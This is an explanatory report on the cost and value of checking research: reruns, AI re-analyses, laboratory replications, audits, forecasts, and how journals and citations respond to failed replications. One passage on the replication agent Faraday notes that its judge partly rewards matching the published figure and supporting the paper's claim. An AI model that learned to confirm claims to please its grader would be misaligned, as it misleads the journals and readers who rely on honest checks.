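According to FORRT, there is also little evidence that checkers try to make replications fail. It describes a project that retested ten effects from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, using protocols revised after comments from the original authors. The effects were about the same size as in the earlier replications, so poor protocols probably weren't the main reason for the disappointing results. However, a study of social priming (the idea that subtle cues change behaviour) found that replications were most likely to succeed when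 an original author was on the team. Those authors may know how to run the experiment properly, or they may bring the same biases to it.

Reviewers can't anticipate every condition an effect depends on. Bryan and colleagues therefore want original authors to publish a guide to the conditions under which they expect their finding to hold. They also suggest that the two sides agree on an analysis plan in advance and include every model they disagree about in a single grid.

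## What verification costs and how to spend a limited budget

Replicating a laboratory study can cost about a thousand times as much as having AI agents re-analyse a paper's data. Funders can afford to re-analyse thousands of papers but replicate only a few, so they need a way to choose which ones to replicate.

### The price of each check

A rerun costs little unless the original computation was expensive. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports total model fees of about $34 for several reruns of computing studies. The researchers estimate that AI cut their effort to between a quarter and a sixth of the usual amount, but they based the comparison on their memory of similar work. In machine learning, where a rerun may mean training a model again, SAI put the median cost at about $8,900.

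Some of that work can be reused. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports model fees of $139.61 per paper for turning 36 machine-learning papers into packages that other agents can easily rerun. Each reuse saves $11 to $18 per paper, so a package must be reused 8 to 13 times to recover its cost.

Re-analysis has become much cheaper. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had agents run multiverse analyses of ten papers, at a median cost of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. They chose only papers that came with the data and enough code or documentation to reproduce the main result. They also gave 150 agents six questions about one set of stock-market data, which cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. A similar project with people took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years. However, the agents used a narrower range of methods. All 150 estimated change by fitting a trend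 line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may partly explain this.

Dataset audits have no established price, because nobody runs them routinely. An inspector who compares two methods on ten datasets, with 100 tuning trials per method on each dataset, needs 2,000 training runs. One machine can finish them in a day and a half if each run takes a minute, or in 12 weeks if each takes an hour. The inspector also has to get the method working, and the closest estimate of that cost is the $140 from *ReproBridge*.

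| Check | Money per paper | Time and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | From a few dollars in model fees to about $8,900 in machine learning | Hours to weeks, mostly unattended |
| Re-analysis | $28 to $96 with agents | About 3 hours of agent time, or 13 working days for a human team |
| Dataset audit | No published figure | Perhaps 2,000 training runs, plus setting up the method |
| Laboratory replication | About $53,000, or $75,000 with overheads | Nearly four years, with specialist laboratories |

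The replication figures come from cancer research, and an online survey experiment would cost far less.

### The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology

From 2013 to 2020, the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, and Science Exchange, a marketplace for laboratory services, tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer papers. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why the other 143 experiments were not completed.

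| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Selected | 193 |
| Still in the project after exchanges with the original authors | 110 |
| Submitted to a journal as Registered Reports | 97 |
| Accepted | 87 |
| Started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

Most of the losses came before any laboratory work. The team needed the original data to work out how many animals or cell samples to use, but only four of the 193 experiments had any public data. After writing to the authors, the team still had no data for 68% of the experiments. None of the experiments was described fully enough to repeat without asking questions. Papers left out details such as the density of the cells or how the researchers had injected the mice. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and gave no help or did not reply for 32%.

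The team also asked for materials that it couldn't buy, such as particular cell lines, for 136 experiments. The original researchers offered to share them for 94, but the materials didn't always arrive. In one case, the legal agreement for a piece of DNA was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team remade the DNA itself.

Once experiments started, the biology often behaved differently, and two thirds of them needed changes to a protocol that experts had already reviewed. The team could make the changes in full in only 41% of those cases. One experiment required at least 80% of a group of cancer cells to carry an added gene, and the team gave up on it after repeated attempts with new cells and advice from the original authors. That experiment never tested the original claim, so it can't count as a failed replication. The team also stopped some workable experiments to save money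 for others that were further along.

The process took an average of 197 weeks per paper, including 90 weeks of experiments. The budget was $25,000 per paper, but the actual cost averaged $52,574, excluding administration and donated materials. The paper's discussion gives this as a cost per experiment, but it equals the total of $1,524,640 divided by 29, the number of papers with accepted protocols. Dividing the total by the 23 papers that produced results gives about $66,000 per paper.

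Errington, Mathur and colleagues report in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that the 50 experiments tested 158 effects. Among the positive effects, the median replication effect was 85% smaller than the original. Of the 97 positive effects with a usable significance test, 43% were significant in the same direction, compared with about 87% expected if the original estimates were right. When replication meant meeting at least three of five criteria, 40% of the positive effects and 80% of the null effects replicated, or 46% overall. Null effects were easier to replicate because a small experiment often finds no effect even when one exists.

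These rates may not apply to the 143 experiments that the team didn't complete. Researchers who keep good records and answer questions may also do more reliable work, in which case the full set would have done worse.

### When a replication is worth its price

At these prices, repeating a study competes with new research for funding. *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, compares the two for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and estimates that about 1.4% of the NIH budget should go to replication. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had suggested at least 20%, almost $10 billion, at his confirmation hearing for health secretary.

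Its method treats a replication as a way to stop other researchers from building on a false result:

return = chance of overturning the study × later research saved, in papers × cost of a new paper ÷ cost of the replication

A return of 1 means the replication saves as much research money as it costs. IFP estimates that a new paper costs $300,000 and a replication costs $75,000.

An ordinary biomedical paper that will collect 50 citations in 15 years still has about 39 of them to come three years after publication. IFP assumes that a failed replication reduces citations by 10% in the first year and 35% after a few years, which would prevent about ten. Most citations have little influence on the citing paper, and IFP's figures imply that preventing one redirects about 3.6% of a study. The ten are therefore worth a little over a third of a paper, or about $110,000. The replication has an 11%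 chance of overturning the study, so the expected saving is $12,000 and the return is 0.16.

| Paper, three years after publication | Citations over 15 years | Chance of overturning it | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 11% | 0.16 |
| Influential and slightly doubtful | 200 | 20% | 1.36 |
| Very influential and widely doubted | 600 | 33% | 7.77 |

Delay lowers the return on a replication. For the influential, slightly doubtful paper, the return falls from 1.36 to 0.71 if the replication comes six years after publication instead of three, because much of the follow-up research has already happened by then. NIH grants can take 8 to 20 months from application to award, so IFP recommends a faster route for replications.

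The 11% is a rough guess based on the Institute for Replication's re-analyses, not on repeated biomedical experiments. IFP counts the 3.5% of papers that the re-analyses overturned and half of the 16.5% that they substantially weakened. But the conclusion about ordinary papers doesn't depend much on this guess, since the chance of overturning one would have to be 69% for the replication to break even.

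The budget figure is less certain. IFP simulated the citations and reliability of NIH papers and found that about 7% would give a return above 1.5 if replicated. Replicating all of those would cost $675 million a year. The simulation identifies these papers with certainty, while a real funder has to guess and will waste some of the money. On the other hand, the return counts only savings on research. A false result that guides treatment can kill patients, and preventing this could justify a replication that saves no research money.

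### Importance and doubt

*Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) bases this kind of choice on a claim's replication value, the most that researchers could expect to gain by replicating it. That value depends on how much it matters to be right about the claim and how uncertain the claim is now. The Stroop effect, for example, is that people are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells another colour. The effect is important, but students in hundreds of psychology classes replicate it every year and nobody doubts it, so another 20 replications would add almost nothing.

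A funder with thousands of candidate studies needs a quicker measure. Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, estimate importance from citations per year and uncertainty from the original sample size. If uncertainty falls with the square root of the sample size, as a standard error does, a study with 10 citations a year and 25 participants scores 10 ÷ 5, or 2. A study with 40 citations a year and 2,500 participants scores 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8, so the less cited study ranks first.

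Both measures are crude. Journal citations don't measure a paper's influence on doctors or governments, and an old paper's past citation rate usually overstates its future one. Sample size doesn't reveal p-hacking or a bad design. The score also ignores the replication's cost and feasibility, though problems of this kind stopped most of the cancer experiments. Isager and colleagues don't want funders to rely on the score until someone has validated it.

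Some psychologists would let individual researchers replicate whatever interests them, as with original studies. That seems reasonable when researchers use their own time, but a public funder has to reject some proposals. When the Dutch science funder set aside €3 million for replications, it could support only about 10% of the proposals each year.

### Predicting which claims will fail

A good forecast of whether a claim will replicate would measure doubt better than sample size does. Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* describes a public competition for automated forecasts, run by the Center for Open Science. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers compared these forecasts with the results of real replications.

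The accuracy measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time, which requires no knowledge of the claims, scores 0.25.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of top-rated fifth / bottom-rated fifth |
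|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 percentage points apart |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% / 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% / 29% |

The forecasts in the third round still separated strong claims from weak ones, but many were overconfident, especially for the claims rated highest. The scores also overstate the accuracy a funder could expect, because Tyner shows only each team's best set of predictions in each round, and a funder has to pick a model before knowing which one will do best.

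Roughly half of all the claims replicated, so a funder choosing claims at random would see about half of its replications fail. In the last two rounds, 67% and 71% of the bottom-rated claims failed, so a funder using the forecasts would have found about a third to two fifths more failures for the same money. But in IFP's calculation, choosing a paper with four times as many citations raises the return at least fourfold, so for now it is more useful to know which papers matter than to predict which will fail.

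Prediction markets are another way to forecast whether a claim will replicate. Traders buy and sell shares that pay out if it does, and the price serves as a probability. In *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026) assess an experiment from April 2023 in which 97 researchers and a set of trained software agents traded in human, AI and mixed markets. The markets covered 30 claims, five from each of six fields.

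In psychology, the average gap between price and outcome was 0.378 for the human market, 0.523 for the mixed one and 0.528 for the AI one. Pricing every claim at 0.5 would have given a gap of 0.5. In economics, the human and mixed markets had almost the same gap, and in marketing and education the AI market had a smaller gap than the mixed one. With five claims per field, all of these differences could easily be luck. The AI market priced every claim between about 0.62 and 0.76, so it predicted success for all 30, and a funder couldn't have used those predictions to choose between claims. The agents are more than three years old, and current models may do better.

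### Random audits

If checkers choose only famous or doubtful papers, researchers whose papers are neither know their work won't be checked. In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated what happens when any established laboratory might face an audit.

In the simulation, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory starts with enough effort per study to keep its false-positive rate at 5%. Laboratories that put less effort into each study test more hypotheses and publish more, and the most productive ones are more likely to found new laboratories, which copy their habits. Without audits, standards collapsed in 99.8% of runs, and the false-positive rate rose to 67%.

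At regular intervals, auditors then examined the whole record of one laboratory with at least 50 papers. They closed the laboratory if its false-positive rate was in the worst third. If it survived, it increased its effort, as did the laboratories it had founded or come from. Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented the collapse in 71% of runs, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%.

Closing laboratories did not help prevent the collapse. Audits of 1.35% of papers prevented it in 90% of simulation runs without closing any laboratories. When audits closed laboratories but didn't make anyone work more carefully, they prevented it in only 0.4% of runs. The result depends on the untested assumption that an audit makes a laboratory and those related to it more careful. Audits also failed in every run where the laboratories began with a false-positive rate of about 7% instead of 5%. Real rates may already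 be higher than 7%, so a real programme might need far more audits.

Barnett and colleagues also assumed that auditors could tell which findings were false, though adding a 20% error made no difference. In a separate scenario, where auditors looked only for visible mistakes such as switched outcomes, false positives fell from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers.

They estimate that auditing 1.94% of NIH-funded papers would cost $15.9 million a year, or about $8,700 per paper, which is one auditor's monthly salary. But their method has each auditor check ten papers a month, which would reduce the total to about $1.6 million. Either sum is small compared with the $675 million in IFP's plan, because the auditors would read records rather than repeat experiments.

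### How large a penalty would have to be

Random audits can't rely on punishment alone because the penalty would have to be very large. Suppose inspectors audit 1% of claims and catch 86% of the false ones they examine, close to the rate calculated earlier for an inspector with ten fresh datasets. They will then expose 0.86% of all false claims. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the penalty must be at least 1 ÷ 0.0086, or about 116, times what the author gains from a false claim.

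If auditors also wrongly reject 5% of the sound claims they examine, an honest author has a 0.05% chance of receiving the same penalty. The author's expected loss is 0.0005 × 116, or about 6% of the gain from a false claim.

| Share of claims audited | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Honest claims penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 116 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 12 | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 1 in 40 |

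The honest author's expected loss is 6% in every row, because it depends only on the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the detection rate. More audits spread the loss among more people in smaller amounts. To reduce the expected loss, inspectors have to make fewer false accusations, for example by punishing an author only if a second audit agrees with the first. If the two audits were independent, the expected loss would fall to about 0.3%, and the necessary penalty would rise only to 135 times the gain. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because an honest result that was partly due to luck will look exaggerated in both audits.

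Few penalties short of ending a career are as large as 116 times the gain from one paper, and a flag from a dataset audit isn't proof of misconduct. It would be fairer to audit a larger share of the claims that bring the largest rewards, such as prize-winning ones, and impose a milder penalty. Even then, the threat would deter only authors who suspect that their claim is weak, which leaves out researchers who p-hack in good faith.

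### Cheaper checks and more claims

AI has made it cheap enough to check computational work on a large scale, but it also raises false alarms. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. They had already confirmed that the results for all but ten tasks could be reproduced, and those ten were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly, but got everything right in only 78% of the papers. A journal that treated any mismatch as a failure would wrongly flag about a fifth of sound papers.

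If one paper in ten contains an error and the agent finds every error, two thirds of its flags will still be wrong. Giving the agent the published paper helped it slightly with ordinary tasks but reduced its accuracy at recognising impossible ones from 100% to 63.3%, apparently because it took the expected number from the paper. These tests used Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

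A second agent can catch some errors before a person sees them. In the ten re-analyses by Gao and Xiao, reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and that procedure would have produced plausible numbers. Gao and Xiao still warn against treating the final output as an automatic verdict, because researchers can reasonably disagree about which analyses a paper's results must hold up under.

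Developers have also begun to train agents specifically for replication. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to recreate figures that had been removed from papers. Faraday had an hour and one seventh of a graphics processor for each figure. It directs a larger coding agent, and an AI judge ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks and 60% of tasks from other sciences. The researchers paid human experts £150 to rank each set of attempts, more than the $56 cost of a complete re-analysis by agents.

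Faraday's training may make it bad at detecting false claims. Two of the judge's five criteria reward matching the published figure closely and supporting the paper's claim well. The other three reward a faithful experiment, good use of computing time and honesty, but the training still partly rewards confirming the paper. Someone should test such an agent on papers known to be wrong before a journal relies on it.

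Agents also can't do much about missing data or slow experiments. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) finds that they can design and run a computational replication but struggle to find the new data it needs. In the cancer project, the average paper would still have taken 143 weeks even if AI had designed the experiments and written up the results instantly.

Meanwhile, the number of claims is growing. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that researchers submitted 26.8% more papers to the preprint server arXiv in January to August 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. In mathematics, the number of authors with ten or more submissions rose by 170%. The timing fits the spread of AI but doesn't prove that AI was the cause. In October, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, arXiv limited each submitter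 to two papers a month (*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*).

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model this race with a quantity they call verification pressure:

pressure = number of claims × cost of checking one ÷ checking capacity

When pressure exceeds 1, some claims go unchecked. Authors then gain more by making a paper look good, and beyond a certain point they have no reason to work on getting it right. If AI doubles the number of claims and halves the cost of checking each one, the pressure stays the same. You et al. call this collapse inevitable if checking capacity stays fixed while claims multiply. They want reviewers to use AI to run checks, not to predict review scores.

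Price is no longer the main obstacle to checking computational claims when the files are shared. Having AI agents run a $56 re-analysis of each of arXiv's 40,363 monthly submissions would cost about $2.3 million a month, though far from all of them are suitable. But if the agents flagged 30% of the papers and a person needed a day to examine each flag, the work would occupy about 600 people full time. In laboratory science, AI can speed up the writing of papers much more than the experiments needed to check them, so the pressure on checkers will probably rise.

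A funder with $1 million could run cheap checks on many papers and save most of the money for replications. Re-analysing 1,000 randomly chosen papers that share their data would cost about $56,000. A day of human work on each of 300 flags would add about $135,000 at the salary that Barnett and colleagues assume for auditors. The rest would pay for ten laboratory replications. These should test recent, influential papers that specialists doubt, including some that passed the re-analysis, since a selectively reported result can also pass. If each replication gave IFP's return of 1.36, together they would save about $1 million in research, roughly the cost of the whole programme.

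## From a failed check to a corrected record

After a check fails, the checker normally contacts the authors, who may dispute the result, and then tries to publish it. Some journals print it as a comment on the original paper, sometimes with a reply from the authors. A journal can also issue a correction, which amends the paper, or a retraction, which withdraws it. Published failed replications seldom seem to lead to either, and most researchers who later cite the original paper don't mention them.

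### Comments, corrections and retractions

The *American Economic Review* (AER), a leading economics journal, has an unusually well-documented process for handling comments on its papers. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) studied the 56 comments the AER published from 2010 to 2020. The journal asks the original author to referee each comment, along with other referees. If the original author writes a reply, the commenter can review it too. Original authors replied to 37 of the 56 comments. Robert Moffitt, a former editor, said many people expect a negative comment to set off "many months of back-and-forth debate".

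Commenters often have less standing than the people they criticise. In an average team of commenters, 63% had received fewer than 100 citations in the year before the comment appeared, compared with 22% in an average team of original authors. Comments have also fallen from more than 10% of the journal's papers in the 1980s to 2% or 3% in recent years.

The longest delay usually comes before any debate starts. In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2022) collected published replications of economics papers, including re-analyses as well as studies with new data. About 78% appeared three to eight years after the original, and the rest took 9 to 21 years. They excluded replications that appeared in under three years, so the typical delay is probably somewhat shorter. At least ten of the AER comments appeared within two years. There are few figures on how long journals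 then take to correct or retract a paper.

Retraction requires strong evidence. The publisher Wiley, quoted by Coupé and Reed, requires a major error that would invalidate the paper's conclusions, whether it came from misconduct or an honest mistake. A rerun that exposes a serious coding error can meet this standard, but a failed replication rarely can, because the original paper may have accurately reported a result that arose by chance, which leaves the journal with no error to correct.

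Commenters and original authors also tend to disagree about what a failed check means. In a survey by Ankel-Peters and colleagues, commenters were much more likely than original authors to think that anyone citing the paper should also cite the comment. Sometimes the original authors have a good case. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes replications from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology in which the original authors found problems in the new data. Most of their responses are now posted beside the replication records, but no one had changed a result from "failed" to "inconclusive" because of them.

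*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments in which belief in a finding fell sharply when its authors acknowledged that a failed replication had invalidated it. Belief also fell more when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original study. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* describes a project that invited such admissions from psychologists, who publicly explained why they had lost confidence in their own findings. Their papers had been cited 1,559 times in total.

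Admitting a mistake may harm researchers less than they fear. Coupé and Reed cite a study of researchers who had a paper retracted. Yearly citations to these researchers' earlier papers fell by 6.9% on average, but did not fall if the researchers had reported the error themselves.

### Whether citations fall after a failed replication

Most evidence on how researchers respond to a failed replication comes from counting citations to the original paper. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. The papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated.

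That gap existed before anyone had tried to replicate the papers, so failed replications can't have caused it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a finding is more interesting, though they can't test this with their data. After the replications came out, the gap narrowed by only about 1.2 citations a year, with a margin of error from a widening of 0.6 to a narrowing of 3.1.

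Two other studies used the Reproducibility Project: Psychology alone. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, examined 95 of its replications and found little evidence that citations had adjusted to the results. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 of the original articles and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, an effect not significantly different from zero.

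Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a significant fall in citations after a failed replication. They collected 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and used each paper's earlier citations to help predict how often it would have been cited without the failure. Their model predicts an average of 24.1 citations a year without the failure and 20.8 with it, a drop of 14%. The effect grew over time.

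In economics, Coupé and Reed began with 204 replicated papers, of which 111 had negative replications, 41 positive and 52 mixed. They matched each one with papers that nobody had replicated, from the same year and field and with similar citation counts in each year before the replication. Papers with negative replications were not cited less than their matches afterwards.

Ankel-Peters and colleagues found no general decline in citations after AER comments, and 82% of the original papers received more citations per year afterwards. That increase alone doesn't show that the comments had no effect, because citations of an influential paper often rise for years, but papers from the same issues followed similar trends. Among 40 papers with enough data, citation growth changed significantly after the comment in 23, but citations began to decline significantly in only five.

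| Study | Sample | Comparison | Citations after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 papers, three fields | Papers that replicated | No significant change |
| Schafmeister | 95 replications, psychology | Several contrast groups | Little evidence of a change |
| Von Hippel | 98 papers, psychology | Papers that replicated | 5% to 9% lower, not significant |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 failures, psychology | The same papers before the failure | 14% lower |
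| Coupé and Reed | 204 papers, economics | Similar papers that nobody replicated | No evidence of a fall |
| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | 56 comments, economics | Earlier trend and papers in the same issues | No general fall |

The psychology results conflict less than they seem to. Clark and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 100 failed replications to have an 80% chance of detecting the immediate drop they found. The Reproducibility Project had only about 60, so the two studies based on it could easily have missed a drop of 14%.

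The 14% may also be too high. Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers without a failed replication. If psychologists became warier of all small, surprising studies during the 2010s, citations to these papers would have fallen anyway, and the 14% might include that fall as well as any effect of the replications. A drop of 5% to 15% in psychology seems reasonable given the evidence. The economics studies may be too small to rule out a drop of that size, but they make a large one unlikely.

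A bigger study, now under way, uses a database of over 1,000 replications to compare papers that failed to replicate with matched controls. Weinerova, of Birkbeck, University of London, presented preliminary results in 2026.

Retraction reduces citations much more than a failed replication does. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical papers in which retraction reduced yearly citations by 65% and 69%. At those rates, a paper cited 24 times a year would be cited about eight times a year after retraction, compared with 21 after a failed replication in psychology. Part of the difference is probably due to the stronger evidence behind most retractions.

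These figures also affect whether replications are worth funding. The Institute for Progress calculated its returns by assuming that a failed replication prevents about a quarter of later citations. If it prevented only 14%, the return on replicating an influential, slightly doubtful paper would fall from 1.36 to about 0.7, and the replication would no longer pay for itself. The return for a very influential and widely doubted paper would still be about 4. Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication* objects to treating this drop in citations as fixed, since a funder that paid for replications could also make them harder to ignore. It mentions a replication that was cited 42 times in four years, while the original paper is still cited 200 times a year.

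### What later papers say about the failure

A citation count doesn't show whether the citing paper accepts the finding. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read papers that cited a study after its failed replication was published, and only 12% acknowledged the failure. Von Hippel found that less than 3% of articles citing the original studies also cited the replication attempt. Von Hippel's figure may be lower partly because it includes successful replications, which authors have less reason to mention.

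The AER comments did slightly better, averaging about seven citations a year compared with 74 for the original papers. Even articles in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, which publishes careful reviews of research, usually cited the original without the comment. The original authors cited their criticised papers in 190 later articles but mentioned the comment in only 22.

In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) studied how four psychology findings were cited after they failed to replicate. They chose replications with 23 to 211 times as many participants as the original studies, because it would be reasonable to ignore a weak replication. One of the findings was the facial feedback effect, in which people's expressions influence how they feel. After its replication, favourable citations of the original study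 fell from 88% to 78% of the total, and unfavourable ones rose from 0% to 7%. The share of citing papers that mentioned the replication rose from 13% in 2017 to 41% in 2019, which suggests that awareness of it was slowly spreading.

News of the failed replication did not spread far in research on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. About 78% of citations to the classic 1998 study were favourable both before and after the replication, and only about a fifth of the papers citing the study afterwards mentioned the failure.

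Across the four cases, 60 articles cited both studies and still favoured the original. About half gave a reason, most often that the replication had used different methods or conditions. This is sometimes a fair defence, and readers can at least assess it, which they cannot do when an article never mentions the replication.

### What gets a replication published

Researchers have little to gain professionally from checking a paper. Orley Ashenfelter, another former AER editor, told Ankel-Peters and colleagues that comments earn fewer "points" than other publications in tenure decisions. In a separate review of leading economics journals, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer found that replications meant to police other researchers' work are rare.

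A checker who overturns a result has a better chance of publishing than one who confirms it. In *Incentives for Replication in Economics* (2017), Galiani, Gertler and Romero surveyed journal editors. Almost all would in principle publish a replication that overturned the original, but only 29% would consider one that confirmed it. Similarly, Esther Duflo said as editor of the *American Economic Review* that it publishes comments that overturn results in very influential papers or make a methodological contribution.

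This preference can make a sound finding look doubtful. Suppose ten teams repeat a study of a real effect, each with 80% power. On average, eight confirm the effect and two miss it. If journals publish both failures but only 29% of the confirmations, readers will see two failures and about 2.3 confirmations. The preference also gives checkers a reason to make choices that favour a failure.

Among the economics replications that Coupé and Reed collected, 54% were negative and only 20% clearly positive. Editors' preference for negative results could produce this imbalance, but so could checkers who sensibly choose papers they already doubt. The published replications alone can't show how much each contributes. Large projects that commit to a list of studies and report every outcome avoid the effect of editors' preferences.

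### Journals that accept confirmations

One remedy is to publish replications whatever they find. FORRT, the group behind the replication handbook mentioned earlier, has helped set up *Replication Research*, a journal that is free for authors and readers. According to its *Submissions* page, researchers submitting a reproduction can ask for results-blind review, in which referees assess the work without seeing the results. This option is only for reproductions, but researchers planning a replication can submit a Registered Report, which serves the same purpose.

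The journal also publishes its reviews even when it rejects a paper, so an author can't easily hide the criticism and a failed check leaves some public trace. Before review, the editors run an automated search for replications that the manuscript should have cited.

A journal dedicated to replications makes confirmations easier to publish, but it may not reach the people who read the original paper. Eriksson and Simpson's experiments suggest that a failed replication is less persuasive when it appears in a different journal from the original. The original journal could reduce this problem by linking the paper to any replication, wherever it appeared.

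### Showing replications beside the original

FORRT is trying to provide such links without waiting for journals. Its database, FLoRA, contains over 2,100 pairs of original and replication studies, according to *Did you know this study was replicated?* by Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler. Software searches two large indexes of research for papers presented as replications. A language model helps identify the original study and the outcome, and two people then check every entry. The database is not comprehensive or representative, and probably shares some of the published literature's bias towards failed replications.

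FORRT's *Making Replications Count* lists several tools that use this database. The Replication Atlas lets a reader search for a study or paste in a whole reference list. A browser extension shows replications and retractions next to papers in Google Scholar and other search engines. Another tool scans a researcher's library in Zotero, a reference manager, and tags any study that someone has tried to replicate. FORRT also runs the *FLoRA Citation Impact Explorer*, a website that tracks citations to original studies before and after their replications and is updated weekly.

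These tools will help only if researchers overlook replications because they don't know about them. FORRT is testing this in a randomised trial, described in *FLoRA-Notify* (Wallrich, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). The team plans to email some researchers whose preprints (papers posted online before journal review) cite a study with known replications, and to send nothing to a control group. Whole networks of co-authors are assigned to the same group, because a researcher who received an email might otherwise tell a co-author in the control group.

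The trial counts a preprint as improved if a later version cites a replication or drops the original study. Authors could meet this standard without changing their argument, or by dropping a study that had replicated successfully. The team has published the protocol but no results so far. The *RetractoBot* project at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute designed a similar trial, in which researchers who had cited a retracted paper would receive an email.

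### AI systems that learn from an uncorrected literature

AI systems that search the literature and propose new studies could repeat the same omissions much faster. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that they will make the bias worse. A system asked for ways to improve self-control might find dozens of positive papers on ego depletion, miss the failed replication, and propose another study of the effect. Other systems could then cite its report as further evidence.

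Chauhan measures the distortion with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan estimates the gap at 56 percentage points, based on 92% presented as successful and the 36% that replicated in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. Hung and Fithian estimate that 32% to 47% of the project's original claims were false. Using the remaining 53% to 68% as the true share would reduce the gap to between 24 and 39 points.

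The paper then estimates how much an AI system would amplify the bias by multiplying three numbers: 1.4 for finding sources, 1.3 for writing about them and 1.2 for judging the result, which gives 2.18. Chauhan chose these numbers with other research in mind but did not measure them in any AI research system. The definition also requires each number to be at least 1, so the model can't represent a system that reduces the bias. An AI system that reliably looked up replications would reduce it, and would be more careful than most of the human authors in the citation studies.

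The paper cites better evidence, from other researchers' tests, that chatbots overlook retractions. In one test, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise unreliable, and never mentioned the problem. In another, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells in their answers. Both tests date from 2025, and newer models with access to search may do better. The tests also covered only chatbots' answers, not whole research systems, and Chauhan acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of AI systems mistaking each other's citations for independent replications.

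Chauhan proposes machine-readable databases of null results, disclosure of the literature each system uses, and a score that penalises citing retracted work without a warning. The score would miss most citations of failed findings, because few failed replications lead to a retraction. A system could cite the original ego depletion study as settled fact and still get a perfect score. A better test would also penalise ignoring known replications. Software can already look these up through FLoRA's interface, so developers could run the same system with and without access to it and measure how often each version recommends a finding that failed to replicate.
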